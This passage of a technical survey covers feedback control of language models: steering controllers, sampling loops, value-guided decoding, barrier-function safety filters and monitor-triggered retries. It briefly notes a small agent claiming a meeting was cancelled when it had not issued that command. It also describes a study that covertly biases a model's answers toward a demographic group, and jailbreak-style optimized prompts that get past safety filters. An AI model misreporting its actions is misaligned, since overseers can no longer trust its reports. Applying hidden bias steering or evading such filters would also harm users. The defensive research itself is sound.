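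A controller that works from token to token can't revise a word the model has already written, so it has to act before then. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) studies masked diffusion language models, where this limit is easy to see. These models start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. At every step, the model predicts a word for each remaining blank, and the sampler permanently fixes some of these predictions. The prediction for a blank may change many times before the sampler fixes it.

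The paper is a security study showing that someone with access to the software running the model could push its answers to ambiguous questions toward a chosen demographic group. A PI controller reads the probability of the chosen answer after each step and sets the steering strength for the next one. In the main test, the sampler commits one token per step for 32 steps, and the run then continues for another 32. The controller keeps adjusting the steering strength throughout, but it can't change the answer once its token is fixed.

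Before that moment, Hashmi and colleagues model the probability $p_t$ much like the score in CLABS:

$$p_t = \gamma\,p_{t-1} + b\,\alpha_t + d$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the steering strength, $b$ is the response to steering, $\gamma$ is the share that carries over from one token to the next, and $d$ is the pull toward the model's own answer. A constant strength reaches the setpoint $s^*$ only if it is at least $\bigl((1-\gamma)s^* - d\bigr)/b$. This minimum differs between questions, and if some questions need more strength than others can take without producing broken text, no single constant works for all. An integral term can find the right strength for each question if it does so before the token is chosen. The controller also freezes its integral while the command is outside the allowed range.

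The results on LLaDA-8B, the main model, fit this account. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model picked the targeted group and how often it picked the other group. It also gives the share of unusable answers.

| How the program set the strength | Difference | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8 | 0% |
| Constant, equal to the controller's average | 3.5 | 20.8% |
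| Tuned constant | 4.6 | 2.3% |
| Constant per question, equal to the controller's average on that question | 8.4 | 13.4% |
| PI controller | 16.7 | 7.8% |

Feedback had a much larger effect than a constant correction of equal average strength, and it broke fewer answers. The constant set for each question is a strong comparison because it uses information available only after the controller has run. It may still not be the best constant for that question, since the average includes the controller's early search for the right level.

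Two other results limit the conclusion. The difference was 39.5 points when the targeted group was option A but averaged 5.3 when it was B or C, so the effect depended heavily on the group's position among the answer options. On LLaDA-MoE, another diffusion model, a tuned constant strength beat the controller, 25.6 to 23.3. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when questions need very different strengths and adds little when one strength works for all of them.

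The same loop can work as a defense if the setpoint is zero. The loop reduced the difference from 1.8 points to 0.2, whereas with a constant correction of equal average strength the difference was 2.2. Because the initial difference was small, it is unclear whether the loop could remove a large bias.

An ordinary language model commits each token as soon as it samples it, which leaves even less time for correction. In the hand-worked loop with the weaker integral, the behavior had reached 0.72 after five tokens and first passed the setpoint at token 13. If the fifth word decides the answer, the loop corrects too late, however well it settles afterwards. A designer can start with a sensible fixed push and let feedback adjust it, so that the first tokens don't depend on an integral that is still close to zero.

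### Corrections too small to have any effect

A controller can also fail because its first corrections have no effect. *Closing the Loop* describes this problem in a model that composes music as a sequence of notes. The controller steers through a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation with 4,096 features and keeps only the 128 largest. To raise the pitch, the controller increases the features linked to high notes. If the increase is too small, those features don't reach the top 128, and the autoencoder resets them to zero.

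This creates a dead zone. Suppose a feature survives only if the command is at least 1, the setpoint is 2, and the proportional gain is 0.4. With proportional control alone, the controller commands 0.8, the feature stays at zero, and the error stays at 2, so every later command is also 0.8. Adding an integral term with a gain of 0.05 raises the command by 0.1 at each step, so the command reaches 1 after two steps and the feature appears.

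The paper's Temporal PID controller follows this idea. At each step, it measures the average size of the 32 most relevant features, compares it with a setpoint that rises gradually, and chooses a strength between 0 and 3. With only the proportional term, the average strength was 0.66, which is too weak to get past the cutoff, according to the paper. Adding the integral term raised it to 1.14, and adding the derivative term raised it to 1.16.

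The integral may have done little to reduce the error. The controller limits the running total to 10, and the integral gain for pitch is 0.05, so the integral can add at most 0.5 to the strength. If the ablation used these settings, an average strength of 1.14 means that the average error was still at least 0.64, almost the same as under proportional control alone. The integral seems to have reached its limit and stayed there, adding a nearly constant 0.5.

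The dead zone isn't absolute either. In the test of longer durations, notes averaged 7.99 ticks (the model's unit of time) without steering and 12.33 with a constant strength of 0.5, well below the supposed cutoff of 1. Some features evidently took effect below the cutoff. Before adding an integral to overcome a dead zone, a designer should therefore test several weak constant pushes to find where the effect begins.

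### Constants that were too strong

*Closing the Loop* reports that Temporal PID needs 62 to 67% less steering than a fixed correction of strength 3. For pitch, the controller did about as well with an average strength of 1.15, reaching 72.65 semitones compared with 72.30 for the fixed correction. Its musical quality was slightly better, but the error ranges overlapped. The paper reports no results for pitch with a fixed correction of about 1.15, which might have done as well without feedback.

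For longer notes, the paper tested constant corrections of different strengths. The table compares the controller with a constant correction close to the controller's average. Degradation measures how far the harmony and rhythm depart from those of real orchestral music.

| Method | Average strength | Note length in ticks | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal PID | About 1.0 | 18.87 | 8.45 |
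| Constant | 1.0 | 21.19 | 2.89 |
| Constant | 3.0 | 24.41 | 5.80 |

At equal average strength, a constant correction produced longer notes and better music than the feedback controller. The paper attributes the extra degradation under the controller to changes in strength within each piece. Updating the strength only every 4, 8 or 16 steps didn't help, so rapid jitter is not the cause. The result is clear, but the comparison covers only one small model and 40 pieces per setting.

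The robot study, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, has a similar weakness. Its PID controller sets the steering strength between 0 and 20 to make a robot arm move higher. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 71% of the time with the controller and 27% of the time with a constant strength of 20. But the unsteered robot also succeeded 71% of the time, and the controller changed the arm's average height by no more than 4 millimeters on any set. Constant strengths of 5 and 10 also kept the success rate at about 71% and changed the average height similarly little. The controller's advantage over a constant strength of 20 therefore mainly shows that 20 was too strong.

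## Guided decoding and safety limits

A controller can also work on the text itself by scoring what the model has written so far and changing which tokens the sampler may pick next. Some methods hold the score at a setpoint or maximize it. Others intervene only when the score nears a limit, and several of these come with proofs.

### Mirostat and the sampling cutoff

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) built an early loop of this kind around the sampler. The loop measures surprise, which is $S = -\log_2 P$ bits for a token of probability $P$. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 has 6 bits. The model repeats itself when average surprise is too low, and the text stops making sense when it is too high.

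Samplers usually limit surprise with a fixed cutoff. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Mirostat moves the cutoff after every token. The cutoff $\mu$ starts at twice the target surprise $\tau$ and then follows

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta\,(\tau - S)$$

where $S$ is the surprise of the token just sampled and $\eta$ is the gain. The program converts $\mu$ into a number of tokens to keep, using an estimate of how quickly probability falls with rank. A simpler variant goes down the list of tokens until their surprise reaches a suitable level.

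Suppose the target is 3 bits, the gain is 0.5 and the program drops every token with a surprise above $\mu$.

| Token | Surprise | Error | New cutoff | Least likely token allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 6.0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.0 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 6.0 | 1.6% |

Two predictable tokens widen the choice, and one surprising token narrows it. This is integral control because the cutoff equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past errors, so the average error over $n$ tokens is $(\mu_n - 2\tau)/(\eta n)$. If the cutoff is within 2 bits of its starting value after 200 tokens, average surprise is within 0.02 bits of the target, however much individual tokens vary.

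The loop also saturates. GPT-2's unfiltered text averages about 5 bits of surprise, and a cutoff can only remove unlikely tokens, so Basu and colleagues could not hold surprise at targets above that. At such targets, the update rule would keep raising the cutoff without effect, which control engineers call windup.

In 900-token texts from GPT-2, low fixed values of $k$ or $p$ made surprise fall as the text went on, and high values made it rise. Mirostat reached its target surprise within a few tokens and stayed there. But Basu and colleagues found that repetition depends on the text's average surprise and hardly at all on the sampler. When 43 people rated texts with average surprise between 2.5 and 5 bits, they liked 3 bits best, and they gave similar ratings to Mirostat and top-p texts with the same surprise. So feedback made it easier to reach the right level of surprise, but a fixed cutoff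 that reached the same level did about as well.

A controller can hit a poorly chosen target. In one sample with a setpoint of 1.8 bits, Mirostat achieved 1.83, but the text still repeated a sentence about who would run a project.

### Predicting the final reward

Helpfulness is harder to measure at every token than surprise, so value-guided decoding relies on a value function $V$, a network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues trained one such network, which they call a prefix scorer, to guide a model whose weights stay frozen.

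The sampler then reweights each candidate token $y$ by the predicted reward of the text that would include it:

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\beta V(\text{text} + y)}$$

When it uses the true value function of the best policy, this rule gives the highest expected reward for a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much movement to accept.

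Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. With $\beta = 2$, the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.61 and 0.09. The second token becomes the most likely, but the first can still be sampled.

The loop is closed because each prediction depends on the tokens already sampled. But it has no setpoint, so it keeps pushing toward higher predicted reward even when the text is already good. This exposes it to the over-optimization described earlier for reward models.

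Scoring every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a version that scores only the $k$ most likely tokens and gives all the others the value of the current text. They also search over blocks of several tokens. With four partial answers, the program samples four continuations of each, scores all 16 and keeps the best four.

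A value function's errors can get worse as guidance gets stronger. Researchers usually train it on text from the unguided model, which includes little of the text that guidance produces. If the value function overrates a token by 1, the token's weight is 7 times too large at $\beta = 2$ and 148 times too large at $\beta = 5$. On a summarization task, three earlier methods lost reward once the KL divergence passed 0.4.

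Liu and colleagues try to fix this by retraining the value function. They sample four answers per prompt, label every partial answer with the reward of the finished one, and train the value function on those labels. Then they generate new answers under its guidance and train it again. Their method reached a reward of about 3.5 at a KL divergence of 0.8, where the other methods stayed below 3.2.

The retraining may matter less than the extra samples. In the block search, unguided text earned a reward of 3.2, compared with 4.15 for the best earlier method, 4.25 after one round of the new training and 4.3 after two. These rewards also come from the same reward model that supplied the training labels. As an outside check, GPT-4 preferred guided answers to unguided ones in 77.5% of comparisons on a dialogue task.

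Using an ordinary reward model on partial text works less well. ARGS, which does this, reached only 3.55 in the same block search. Rashid likewise concludes in a doctoral thesis that stable guidance needs reward models designed for the token level.

### RE-Control: following the gradient of a value function

RE-Control avoids scoring candidates one by one. Kong and colleagues choose a correction $u_t$ at each token to maximize

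$$E[R] - \lambda \sum_t \|u_t\|^2$$

where $R$ is the reward of the finished answer and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large corrections.

The method first samples several answers per prompt from the unsteered model, scores them and records the model's state $s_t$ at every token. The value function is then trained to predict the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token, to match its own prediction one token later. Information about the reward therefore spreads backward through the answer. This training rule is the Bellman equation of control theory for a problem whose only reward comes at the end.

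During generation, the program starts with $u = 0$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla V(s + u)$$

a limited number of times. The gradient $\nabla V$ is the direction in which predicted reward rises fastest. For a one-number state, let $V(s) = -(s-2)^2/2$, which peaks at 2. From $s = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, three steps give corrections of 0.20, 0.38 and 0.54. Stopping there keeps the state near where the model put it, so the small step and the early stop do the work of the penalty $\lambda$.

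In their experiments, Kong and colleagues edited only the last layer's output, which the model multiplies by a matrix $W$ to get token scores. An edit $u$ therefore adds $Wu$ to those scores and can affect later tokens only through the token it helps select. In this form, RE-Control is another way of reweighting tokens, but it uses gradients of a small network instead of a separate prediction for each candidate.

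The table gives average reward, followed by the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own preferred answer.

| Method | Vicuna 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 5.89 / 57.6% | 3.44 / 42.3% |
| Fixed edit | 5.91 / 64.3% | 3.45 / 52.6% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 5.91 / 66.0% | 4.01 / 52.3% |
| Guided decoding with a prefix scorer | 6.11 / 74.6% | 4.40 / 49.6% |
| RE-Control | 6.21 / 75.6% | 3.51 / 58.0% |
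| RE-Control with prompt instructions | 6.27 / 80.3% | 4.08 / 62.6% |

Reward and GPT-4's judgments agree on Vicuna but not on Falcon. On Falcon, the prefix scorer raised reward the most but still lost to the fixed edit in GPT-4's judgment, while RE-Control barely changed reward and won the most comparisons of any single method. RE-Control's advantage there is therefore hard to attribute to reward, which its feedback loop was built to raise.

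### Later tests of RE-Control

*Pref-CTRL* reran RE-Control with its official code on Vicuna 7B and one newer model. It also changed how the value function is trained, adding one term that separates preferred from rejected answers and another that keeps the value of generated answers close to that of preferred ones. Adding only the first term sometimes lowered the win rate, which the paper attributes to over-optimization.

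One of its comparisons is directly relevant to whether feedback is worth using, because it includes conditional steering, a method by Lee and colleagues that checks the prompt once and then applies a fixed vector. The table shows how often three judge models preferred each method's answers to the dataset's preferred answers when the methods were applied to an 8-billion-parameter Hermes model.

| Method | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge |
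|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several samples | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| One check, then a fixed vector | 86.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| *Pref-CTRL* | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 86.8% | 78.7% | 75.8% |

Two of the three judges slightly preferred the single check to either per-token controller, and the third preferred the controllers by about four points. With 1,000 test prompts, the half-point gap between RE-Control and *Pref-CTRL* under the GPT-5.1 judge amounts to five answers. The table has no row for the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improved on it.

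Both controllers take 100 gradient steps at every token. Reward was highest with 100 steps and a step size of 0.5, and it fell when either was larger.

### Barrier functions

A controller that always pushes upward alters text that needed no help. A barrier function triggers a correction only near a limit. Let $h$ be a score that is positive in the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The rule is

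$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-a)\,h_{\text{now}}, \qquad 0 < a \le 1$$

With $h = 0.4$ and $a = 0.2$, the next value must be at least 0.32, and the one after that at least 0.256. The score may keep falling, but each step can lower it by at most a fifth of its current value, so it never crosses zero. If the text starts outside the region, at −0.4, the same rule requires the next value to be at least −0.32, which moves the text back gradually. With $a = 1$, the rule becomes a plain threshold that allows any step ending inside the region.

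The program filters tokens by scoring the text that each candidate would produce, removing candidates that score below the bound, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Here the current score is 0.4 and the bound is 0.32.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Score afterwards | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
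| D | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

A plain threshold would have kept A. Among all distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, the one closest to the original in KL divergence comes from simply rescaling the probabilities of the permitted tokens. The divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the permitted tokens' total original probability, which is 0.69 here. If that total had been only 1%, the divergence would be 4.6, and the text would probably read oddly.

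CBF-LLM, by Miyaoka and Inoue, applies barriers at the level of text. According to *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), it takes its barrier from a text classifier and solves a constrained optimization problem while decoding, which can slow generation considerably. A text-level barrier can also block harmless text because the classifier has trouble judging unfinished sentences. After "I have an hour to", the word "kill" might lower the score enough to be filtered out, even though the next word would have been "time".

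### The smallest sufficient edit

A barrier can also limit activations. If the score is linear, $h(z) = w^\top z + c$, and a proposed activation $z$ falls short of the bound by $\Delta$, the smallest edit that closes the gap is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

With $w = (3, 4)$, a score of 0.2 and a bound of 0.32, the shortfall is 0.12 and the edit is (0.0144, 0.0192). An activation that already meets the bound stays as it is.

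LiSeCo (Cheng and Amo Alonso) and activation capping, both described earlier, are special cases with $a = 1$. Neither limits how fast the activation may approach the edge.

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses a curved boundary instead. Its barriers are small neural networks that read layer 20. They learn from answers labeled safe or unsafe, and every token of an unsafe answer counts as an unsafe example, including its harmless opening words. When the score at token $t$ is negative, the program looks for the smallest change to the activation that satisfies

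$$\nabla h(z_t)^\top (z_t' - z_{t-1}) \ge -a\,h(z_t)$$

where $z_t'$ is the edited activation and $z_{t-1}$ the one for the previous token. Because the condition is linear in $z_t'$, a formula gives the answer and no search is needed.

Suppose the score was −0.2 at the previous token and is now −0.5, and $a = 0.01$. The edited score must exceed the previous token's score by 0.005, so the edit raises the current score by 0.305, to about −0.195. This reverses the latest drop and recovers a little more, but the activation is still outside the permitted region. Tran and colleagues state that one step doesn't guarantee entry.

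### What BarrierSteer achieved

Tran and colleagues tested four models on prompts written to draw out harmful answers. They used 320 harmful behaviors for training and 80 others for testing. The second column of results covers prompts optimized against the defended model. The third shows refusals of harmless prompts, and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each cell gives the rate without and then with BarrierSteer.

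| Model | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, optimized prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

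The near-zero rates in the first column are impressive, but the training data used the same nine ways of writing prompts. Against the optimized prompts, which were not in the training data, results ranged from almost complete protection on Llama2-7B to failure in half the cases on Gemma-2-9B. The failure rate on Gemma had a standard deviation of 23 points across five runs.

Math accuracy on Qwen2-1.5B fell by almost half. The size of the correction may not be the cause, because accuracy was the same at a tenth of the strength, and plain vector addition and two other steering methods lowered it to a similar level. Raising the steering strength $a$ from 0.01 to 1 on this model cut harmful answers to optimized prompts from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered a general knowledge score from 55.7% to 37.8%.

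In another experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues separated the decision to steer from the correction by using the learned barrier only to trigger a fixed correction. The rate of harmful answers fell from 19.5% to 18.2% with a fixed vector and to 12.5% with directional ablation. BarrierSteer, which uses the same detector but computes its correction from the current activation, reduced the rate to zero. The researchers did not match the sizes of the corrections, however, and the fixed vector was weak even when applied at all times, lowering the rate only to 19.0%.

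Several barriers can work together. Tran and colleagues combine scores $h_1, \dots, h_K$ into a smooth version of their minimum:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_k e^{-\kappa h_k}$$

For scores of 0.5 and 0.2 and $\kappa = 10$, the combined score $H$ is 0.195, just below the smaller score. If $H$ is positive, every individual score is too. Combining 14 barriers for different kinds of harm in this way lowered Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%. The rate averaged 4.7% with a single barrier and was 2.9% with linear barriers combined in the same way.

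That result used $\kappa = 0.01$. At this setting, $H$ is roughly the average score minus 264 ($\ln(14)/0.01$). Unless the learned scores run into the hundreds, $H$ would be negative even for harmless text, and the program would steer almost every token. The results for the combined barriers cover harmful answers but not general ability, so the effect of this steering on general ability is unknown. With $\kappa = 50$, which keeps $H$ close to the true minimum of the scores, the rate of harmful answers was 7.6%.

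The method's correction took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that enforces linear limits by gradient descent.

### Keeping a distance from the edge

An ordinary barrier allows the score to get arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error in the classifier or the correction can push it past the limit. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin to a filter from *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025).

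Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 filter in which a classifier scores the last token's activation while the controller changes the first token's. This change reaches the last token only through attention. In the model's equations, it affects the score's rate of change first and the score itself later. The filter therefore has to limit both. One such rule requires $\dot h + 2h$ to stay positive, where $h$ is the score and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. At $h = 0.4$ and $\dot h = -0.5$, the sum is 0.3, which is acceptable. At $h = 0.2$ and the same rate, it is −0.1, so the filter should have acted sooner.

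The new filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the score approaches a margin $\varepsilon$:

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.41 at $h = 0.3$, 1.10 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.101. The designer also picks a comfortable level $h_c$, and if the penalty exceeds $V(h_c)$, the filter requires the excess to shrink at a set rate. With $h_c = 0.3$ and a rate of 2, a score of 0.15 must rise by at least 0.10 per unit of time, while a score of 0.4 may fall by up to 0.28. Singh and colleagues prove that the score then never drops below the lower of its starting value and $h_c$.

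The margin can absorb a known classifier error. The filter needs derivatives, and many classifiers aren't smooth enough to provide them, so the program works with a smooth copy. If the copy is never off by more than 0.03 and the filter keeps the copy's score at least 0.05 from the edge, the original classifier's score stays at least 0.02 from the edge:

$$0.05 - 0.03 = 0.02$$

The guarantee holds only if the error is at most 0.03 for every activation the filter could receive. An average error of 0.03 on a test set is not enough, since the guarantee fails if the largest error is 0.06. The subtraction also does not protect against harmful text that the original classifier scores as safe.

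Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the score's closest distance to the edge was typically 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the 2025 filter, and it never crossed the edge with either. The new filter still violated its own margin in 1.3% of runs, probably because the program applied corrections at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous ones. Under a worst-case disturbance of 0.1, the score crossed the edge in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the old.

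These gains required much larger corrections, averaging 24.2 in size, 56 times the older filter's 0.43. The comparison also omits a simple alternative, which is to run the older filter on $h - 0.1$ instead of $h$. This moves the filter's boundary inward by the same margin, so testing it would show what the growing penalty adds.

### What the proofs cover

All these guarantees apply to a score. Tran and colleagues prove that BarrierSteer's correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned score, as long as one step of generation behaves roughly as the method assumes. They state in their appendix that this is not a worst-case safety guarantee. Training data can't cover every activation, and an activation that looks safe at layer 20 can still lead to unsafe text after the later layers and sampling.

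The margin theorem is stronger, but it applies to an idealized transformer in which depth is continuous and treated as time.

| What the margin proof assumes | What a deployed model has |
|---|---|
| Corrections at every instant of a continuous process | A fixed number of layers and corrections at some of them |
| No causal masking, rounding or random sampling | All three |
| A push of any size | A strength beyond which the text breaks down |
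| A smooth score that always responds to the push | Flat regions where the push has little or no effect |
| A start inside the margin, with the score not falling too fast | Prompts that may start anywhere |

The most consequential of these assumptions is that control is unlimited. The correction equals the shortfall divided by the strength of the response, so a shortfall of 0.12 needs a correction of 0.12 when the response is 1, and 12 when it is 0.01. Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee when the correction has a maximum, and every actuator measured earlier had one. Limits on control can also rule out some outputs entirely. Nosrati and colleagues describe a theorem about self-attention in which a limited number of control tokens cannot produce certain outputs, whichever tokens are chosen.

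The proof also requires verifying, for the model's actual weights, that the first token can influence the last one throughout the region where the filter will operate. A general result shows that this condition holds for almost all weights at any one state, but that doesn't establish it for a particular model over a whole region. Singh and colleagues checked this condition for their two-token example and make no claim about practical safety.

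### When no permitted token exists

A score is strictly a barrier function only if every state offers at least one move that satisfies the rule. Training a classifier on examples does not guarantee this. For example, if the score is 0.05 and $a = 0.2$, the next score must be at least 0.04. If the best candidate reaches only 0.03, the filter rejects every candidate and leaves nothing to sample.

Sometimes the search was too narrow, and a permitted token lies further down the list. Looking further takes more classifier runs and may turn up only tokens that make no sense in context. The program can also raise $a$ for one step. At $a = 0.5$ the bound drops to 0.025, and the candidate at 0.03 becomes available. The text stays inside the region but moves closer to the edge, so it will be harder to find a permitted token at the next step.

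Ending the answer adds no words, so a text-level score stays the same. As long as that score isn't negative, ending the answer satisfies the rule, and a filter that never removes the end token always has at least one option left. However, the answer may break off mid-sentence or just before a warning that the reader needed. A fixed closing message is often better, provided someone has checked that it is acceptable after any text.

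If the text is already outside the allowed region, stopping generation does not remove the violation, so the program has to withhold the answer or go back to an earlier point.

In theory, a filter that edits activations can usually satisfy its rule, because some edit will work whenever the score responds to edits at all. When the score doesn't respond, the algorithm of Singh and colleagues continues only if the score is already changing as required, and otherwise declares the certificate unavailable. A real system should also declare the certificate unavailable when the edit it needs exceeds its maximum strength. If it applied the largest allowed edit and continued, the filter would be logged as active even though the guarantee no longer held.

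## Retrying when a monitor raises an alarm

A program has to abandon its text when a filter leaves no permitted token or a monitor rejects the finished answer. It then has five options.

| Response | What happens next | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | The model answers the same prompt again | A full answer per attempt | The new answer has the same fault |
| Go back | The program deletes recent tokens or undoes the last step, and the model continues from there | Only the deleted part | The deleted part was fine, or the fault lies further back |
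| Add a warning | The text stays, and a message asks the model to reconsider | A few tokens | The model abandons a correct answer |
| Choose among candidates | The model writes several versions and a score picks one | Several versions | The score picks a bad one |
| Stop | The program sends a fixed message or hands the task to a person | Little computing, perhaps a person's time | The user gets no answer |

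### The arithmetic of retrying

Take an invented monitor that rejects 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. The program generates independent drafts until one passes. If a share $b$ of drafts is bad, the share of released answers that are bad is

$$\frac{0.10\,b}{0.10\,b + 0.95\,(1-b)}$$

and the average number of drafts is one divided by the denominator.

| Bad drafts | Bad released answers | Average drafts |
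|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |

The monitor divides the odds that an answer is bad by 9.5, whatever the odds were before. This is plenty on an easy prompt, but when nine drafts in ten are bad it is far too little, because almost half of the final answers will still be bad.

Retrying gets more prompts answered but doesn't improve the answers that pass. A program that checked one draft and stopped after a rejection would have the same shares of bad answers among those it released. On the hardest 100 prompts of the 90% kind, a single check releases about 18 answers, 9 of them bad, while retrying until a draft passes releases 100 answers, 49 of them bad.

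The result is worse if the monitor's misses are all of one kind. Suppose that, on the 90% prompt, 81% of drafts contain a fault the monitor always detects and 9% contain a fault it never detects. The totals are the same as before, but retrying now removes the first fault completely and raises the second from 9% of drafts to 49% of released answers. More attempts cannot lower that figure; only a different monitor or a better model can.

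### Why a low retry limit makes sense

A program usually can't identify hard prompts in advance, but each rejected draft is evidence that the prompt is hard. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard and produce bad drafts 90% of the time, while the rest produce them 5% of the time. The more drafts the monitor rejects before one passes, the more likely the prompt was hard.

| Draft that passes first | Chance that it is bad |
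|---|---|
| First | 1.6% |
| Second | 8.6% |
| Third | 31% |
| Fourth | 46% |

This gives a way to set the limit. If a bad answer does $c$ times as much harm as a good answer does good, and giving no answer counts as zero, a passing draft is worth releasing only when its chance of being bad is below $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 2$ the cutoff is 33%, so the program should stop after three drafts, and with $c = 4$ it should stop after two.

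In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming tasks until a solution passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then checked it against a much larger hidden set. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more false passes, meaning solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring computing time. For a weak model with a heavy penalty, it could be zero. Weaker models also had more false passes, so some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries.

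Real attempts are not independent either. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites USEagent, an agent that solved 33.2% of software-repair tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five. Some tasks are beyond the agent's ability, so it fails them every time.

A retry limit also needs a defined fallback for when every draft fails the check. On the 90% prompt, three drafts all fail 54% of the time. If the program then releases the last draft anyway, which is an easy mistake to make in code, that draft is bad 99% of the time, and 76% of all users get a bad answer. If the program sends a fixed message instead, 22% of users get a bad answer, 24% get a good one and 54% get the message. The message should be written in advance, because a refusal composed by the model is another draft that can go wrong.

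### When recording a failure makes it likelier

Before a retry, the program has to decide what the model will see of the failed attempt. Most agent software keeps the failed command and its error message in the text, on the theory that the model will learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether small models do. The measure is the change in the log-probability of writing the failed action $a$ again:

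$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C + \text{failure record})$$

Here $C$ is the text before the attempt and $\pi$ is the model's probability. Useful feedback makes $G$ positive. $G$ was negative for all six models tested (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with twelve tools, and for the three of them also tested on program repair. In the office tasks, the probability of the failed action among four candidates rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. In control terms, the feedback has the wrong sign. A second recorded failure of the same command raised the command's log-probability by a further 3.3.

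To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had been received. This left 83% of the effect, so it comes mainly from the model's tendency to copy a command that is already in the text. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference.

The next test let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, always taking its most likely token.

| After a failure, the program | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
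|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the command and error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also has an instruction not to repeat failed commands | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the command with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the command but blocks it during decoding | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused by far the most repetition. Deletion restores the exact text that led to the failure, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same command again. This result conflicts with the advice in *Why Retrying Fails*, where Yang proves that clearing the context always helps. The proof assumes that each new attempt is an independent draw, which holds only if something, such as random sampling, makes it differ from the last one.

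Yang's evidence for contamination is also weak. One agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model attributes this 17-point gap to a lower success rate after a failure, but it fits one free parameter to one number, so it would have matched almost any result. USEagent's fresh attempts fell 37 points short of the rate expected from independent attempts, even though the agent could not see any failed attempts.

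Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks, as the table shows. Many of the small model's errors were not repetitions, such as output stating that a meeting was cancelled when the model had not issued the command. The effect was also weaker in larger models within each family, and nobody has measured it above 1.7 billion parameters with this method, so it may be small or absent in the models that now run most agents. A designer can check this with little effort by comparing the probability of a failed action before and after the program records it.

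### Going back a few tokens

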